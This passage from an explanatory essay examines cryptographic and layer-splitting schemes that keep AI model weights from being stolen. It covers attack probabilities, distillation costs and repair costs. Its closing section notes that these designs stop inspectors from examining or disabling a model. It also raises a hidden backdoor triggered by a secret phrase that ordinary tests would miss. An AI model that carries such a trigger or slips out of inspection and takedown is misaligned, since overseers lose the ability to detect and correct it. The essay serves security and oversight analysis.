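3. The server combines these changes without decrypting them. The shared final layer exists only in encrypted form.
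4. To classify something, an organization runs the public model itself and sends the encrypted result to the server, which applies the secret layer and picks the most likely label.
5. A quorum of organizations converts the encrypted label so that only the organization that asked can read it.

In tests with ten organizations on five tasks, the system classified 61 to 79 percent of examples correctly. One organization working alone classified 20 to 48 percent correctly. The proofs allow for a quorum smaller than the whole group, but in the tests every organization had to take part in each decryption.

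On one processor core, a query took from 443 seconds with four possible labels to 1,713 seconds with a hundred. Kanpak and colleagues project 56 to 255 seconds if a graphics chip does the bootstrapping. Nearly all of this time is spent picking the label under encryption. Returning the score for every label instead would take only 2.6 seconds in the four-label case, but 769 such answers would be enough to calculate the secret layer exactly. Copying the layer from labels alone, a milder form of distillation, takes at least 16 times as many answers.

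The locked part is also very small. With a hundred labels, the final layer has about 77,000 numbers, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the on-board model. Everything else is either public or in plaintext at one of the organizations. This arrangement suits hospitals that each have too little data, but an army with plenty of labeled pictures could train its own replacement for the final layer.

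### Pieces that stop fitting together

Calculating with readable numbers is much faster, so another approach gives each participant a few readable layers and prevents anyone from collecting them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for volunteers who train a model over the internet and want to share the income from it. If one volunteer could leave with the whole model, nobody would need to pay the others.

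If the layers are simply divided among participants, a patient attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every piece. Long and colleagues therefore keep changing the pieces. Where one participant's last matrix V meets the next participant's first matrix U, the first participant picks a random invertible matrix T and shares it with the second. V becomes VT, U becomes T⁻¹U, and both participants delete T. The model still works as before because T and T⁻¹ cancel (VT × T⁻¹U = VU).

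Suppose V turns an input into two numbers by multiplying it by 3 and by 2, and U multiplies those numbers by 1 and 4 and adds the results. An input of 1 gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11. If T is a quarter turn, the new V holds −2 and 3, and the new U holds −4 and 1. The same input still gives (−2) × (−4) + 3 × 1 = 11. But someone who combines the old V with the new U gets 3 × (−4) + 2 × 1 = −10.

To match pieces from different times, an attacker needs the product of all the matrices used between those times. Participants know only the matrices from their own time in the network, and newcomers have to wait long enough to miss at least one change. In modern language models, each layer has a shortcut that carries its input past the main calculation. Because these shortcuts link the two ends of a piece, all the attacker's pieces have to match at once.

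The changes cost very little:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 changes to models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights | Almost no loss of quality |
| Running the 1-billion-weight model, one change every 30 seconds | 3 percent more delay, 0.1 percent more traffic, 10 percent more memory |
| Training GPT-2 models, one change every 100 steps | 1.6 percent more time, same final quality |
| Repairing a model made of mismatched pieces | At least 60 percent of the computing power needed to train from scratch |

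To get the first result, Long and colleagues had to control rounding errors. When they changed 2-byte weights directly, small errors built up until the model became useless, so they kept a more precise copy of each piece on disk and applied the changes to that. They also trained with a newer update rule, Muon, because the standard one, Adam, stores squares of past gradients, which lose the signs needed to apply T.

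If the 60 percent figure held for the two models in this example, repairing mismatched pieces would cost about $37 million for the central model and $1.8 million for the on-board one. Many armies could afford the on-board repair. Long and colleagues also describe a much cheaper attack that works if the same input passes through the network at both times. They consider it impractical for an outsider and easy to prevent.

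### The odds, and when they fail

Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of collecting a matching set as (T − 2)(3pR)^S. Here T is not the matrix but the number of time steps the attack lasts, and every change starts a new step. The attacker controls a share p of all machines, R is the number of copies of each piece, and S is the number of pieces. Take p = 0.1 percent, R = 10, S = 8 and T = one million:

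1. At any one time, ten machines hold copies of a given piece. The chance that the attacker controls at least one of them is about pR, or 1 percent.
2. Participants know the matrix from their own time step, so the attacker can also use pieces from the step before or after. Over three steps, the chance for each piece is about 3 percent.
3. The chance of getting all eight pieces within the same three steps is 0.03⁸, or about 6.6 in ten trillion.
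4. One million steps contain 999,998 such windows, so the total is about 7 in 10 million.

With a change every 30 seconds, a million steps take almost a year. Without the changes, an attacker who kept rejoining would almost certainly have collected every piece of the model in that time.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the share of machines it controls. By the paper's more exact formula, an attacker with 0.3 percent of the machines has about a 0.3 percent chance, and one with 1 percent is almost certain to succeed. The formula assumes that machines change places at random, so the network can lower these odds by keeping each machine in the same position, as Long and colleagues recommend.

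No such rule helps if one authority controls every stage, because it then holds a matching set at every moment and the attacker's chance is 100 percent from the first step. If the central model ran in eight pieces in one army data center, a general could order technicians to save all of them at once. Each 100 GB piece would take 20 seconds to write at 5 GB per second. The general could also order the technicians to turn off the changes.

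Seven independent institutions could run the pieces instead, which would suit the central model better than encrypted computation. Petals, an earlier system that divides a model over the internet without protecting it, has produced up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model. An institution could also withdraw its piece at any time, which would let the officials end a session already under way.

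To match a 5-of-7 rule, the developer could divide the model into 35 pieces, one for each possible group of four institutions, and give each piece only to the three institutions outside that group. Any five institutions together then have every piece, while any four are missing exactly one.

Four institutions in this arrangement would together have about 97 percent of the model. They could keep those layers fixed and train a replacement for the missing one, which would probably cost far less than training from scratch. Even when nobody controls every site, dividing the layers therefore protects the model less than dividing a key would, because four shares of a key reveal nothing about the key.

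The evidence is also limited. Long and colleagues simulated the network on single machines, so they haven't measured real delays between sites or tested for leaks through timing. The largest model they trained had about 1.5 billion weights. In their security argument, they assume that most participants are honest.

### What inspectors lose

If participants train the model this way from the start, a complete readable copy never has to exist, so the officials don't have to track down leftover checkpoints. But this also leaves safety inspectors without a complete copy. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people host harmful AI without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behavior together and keep public measurements of it.

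Encryption causes similar problems. In HE-OFT, the server can't read the changes it combines, so it can't reject a harmful one. Kanpak and colleagues promise only to protect the other participants' data from a dishonest organization, but they don't promise that the shared layer will stay correct.

The officials can still test a locked model by giving it inputs and studying its answers, but that may not be enough for a model that commands weapons. If somebody had trained it to obey a secret phrase, ordinary tests would probably never include the phrase. Examining the weights would give the inspectors another chance to detect this training, though they might still miss it.

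Inspectors could examine a readable copy before the developer encrypts or divides the model, but that would create one more copy to guard, and they would have to repeat the inspection after every update. With divided layers, the institutions could instead agree on inspection software and run it on all the pieces together. But each new matrix also changes the signals that pass between the pieces, so a pattern inspectors found a minute ago may no longer be where they found it. They would have to track every change or ask the institutions to pause the changes, and a pause would give a thief time to collect matching pieces.
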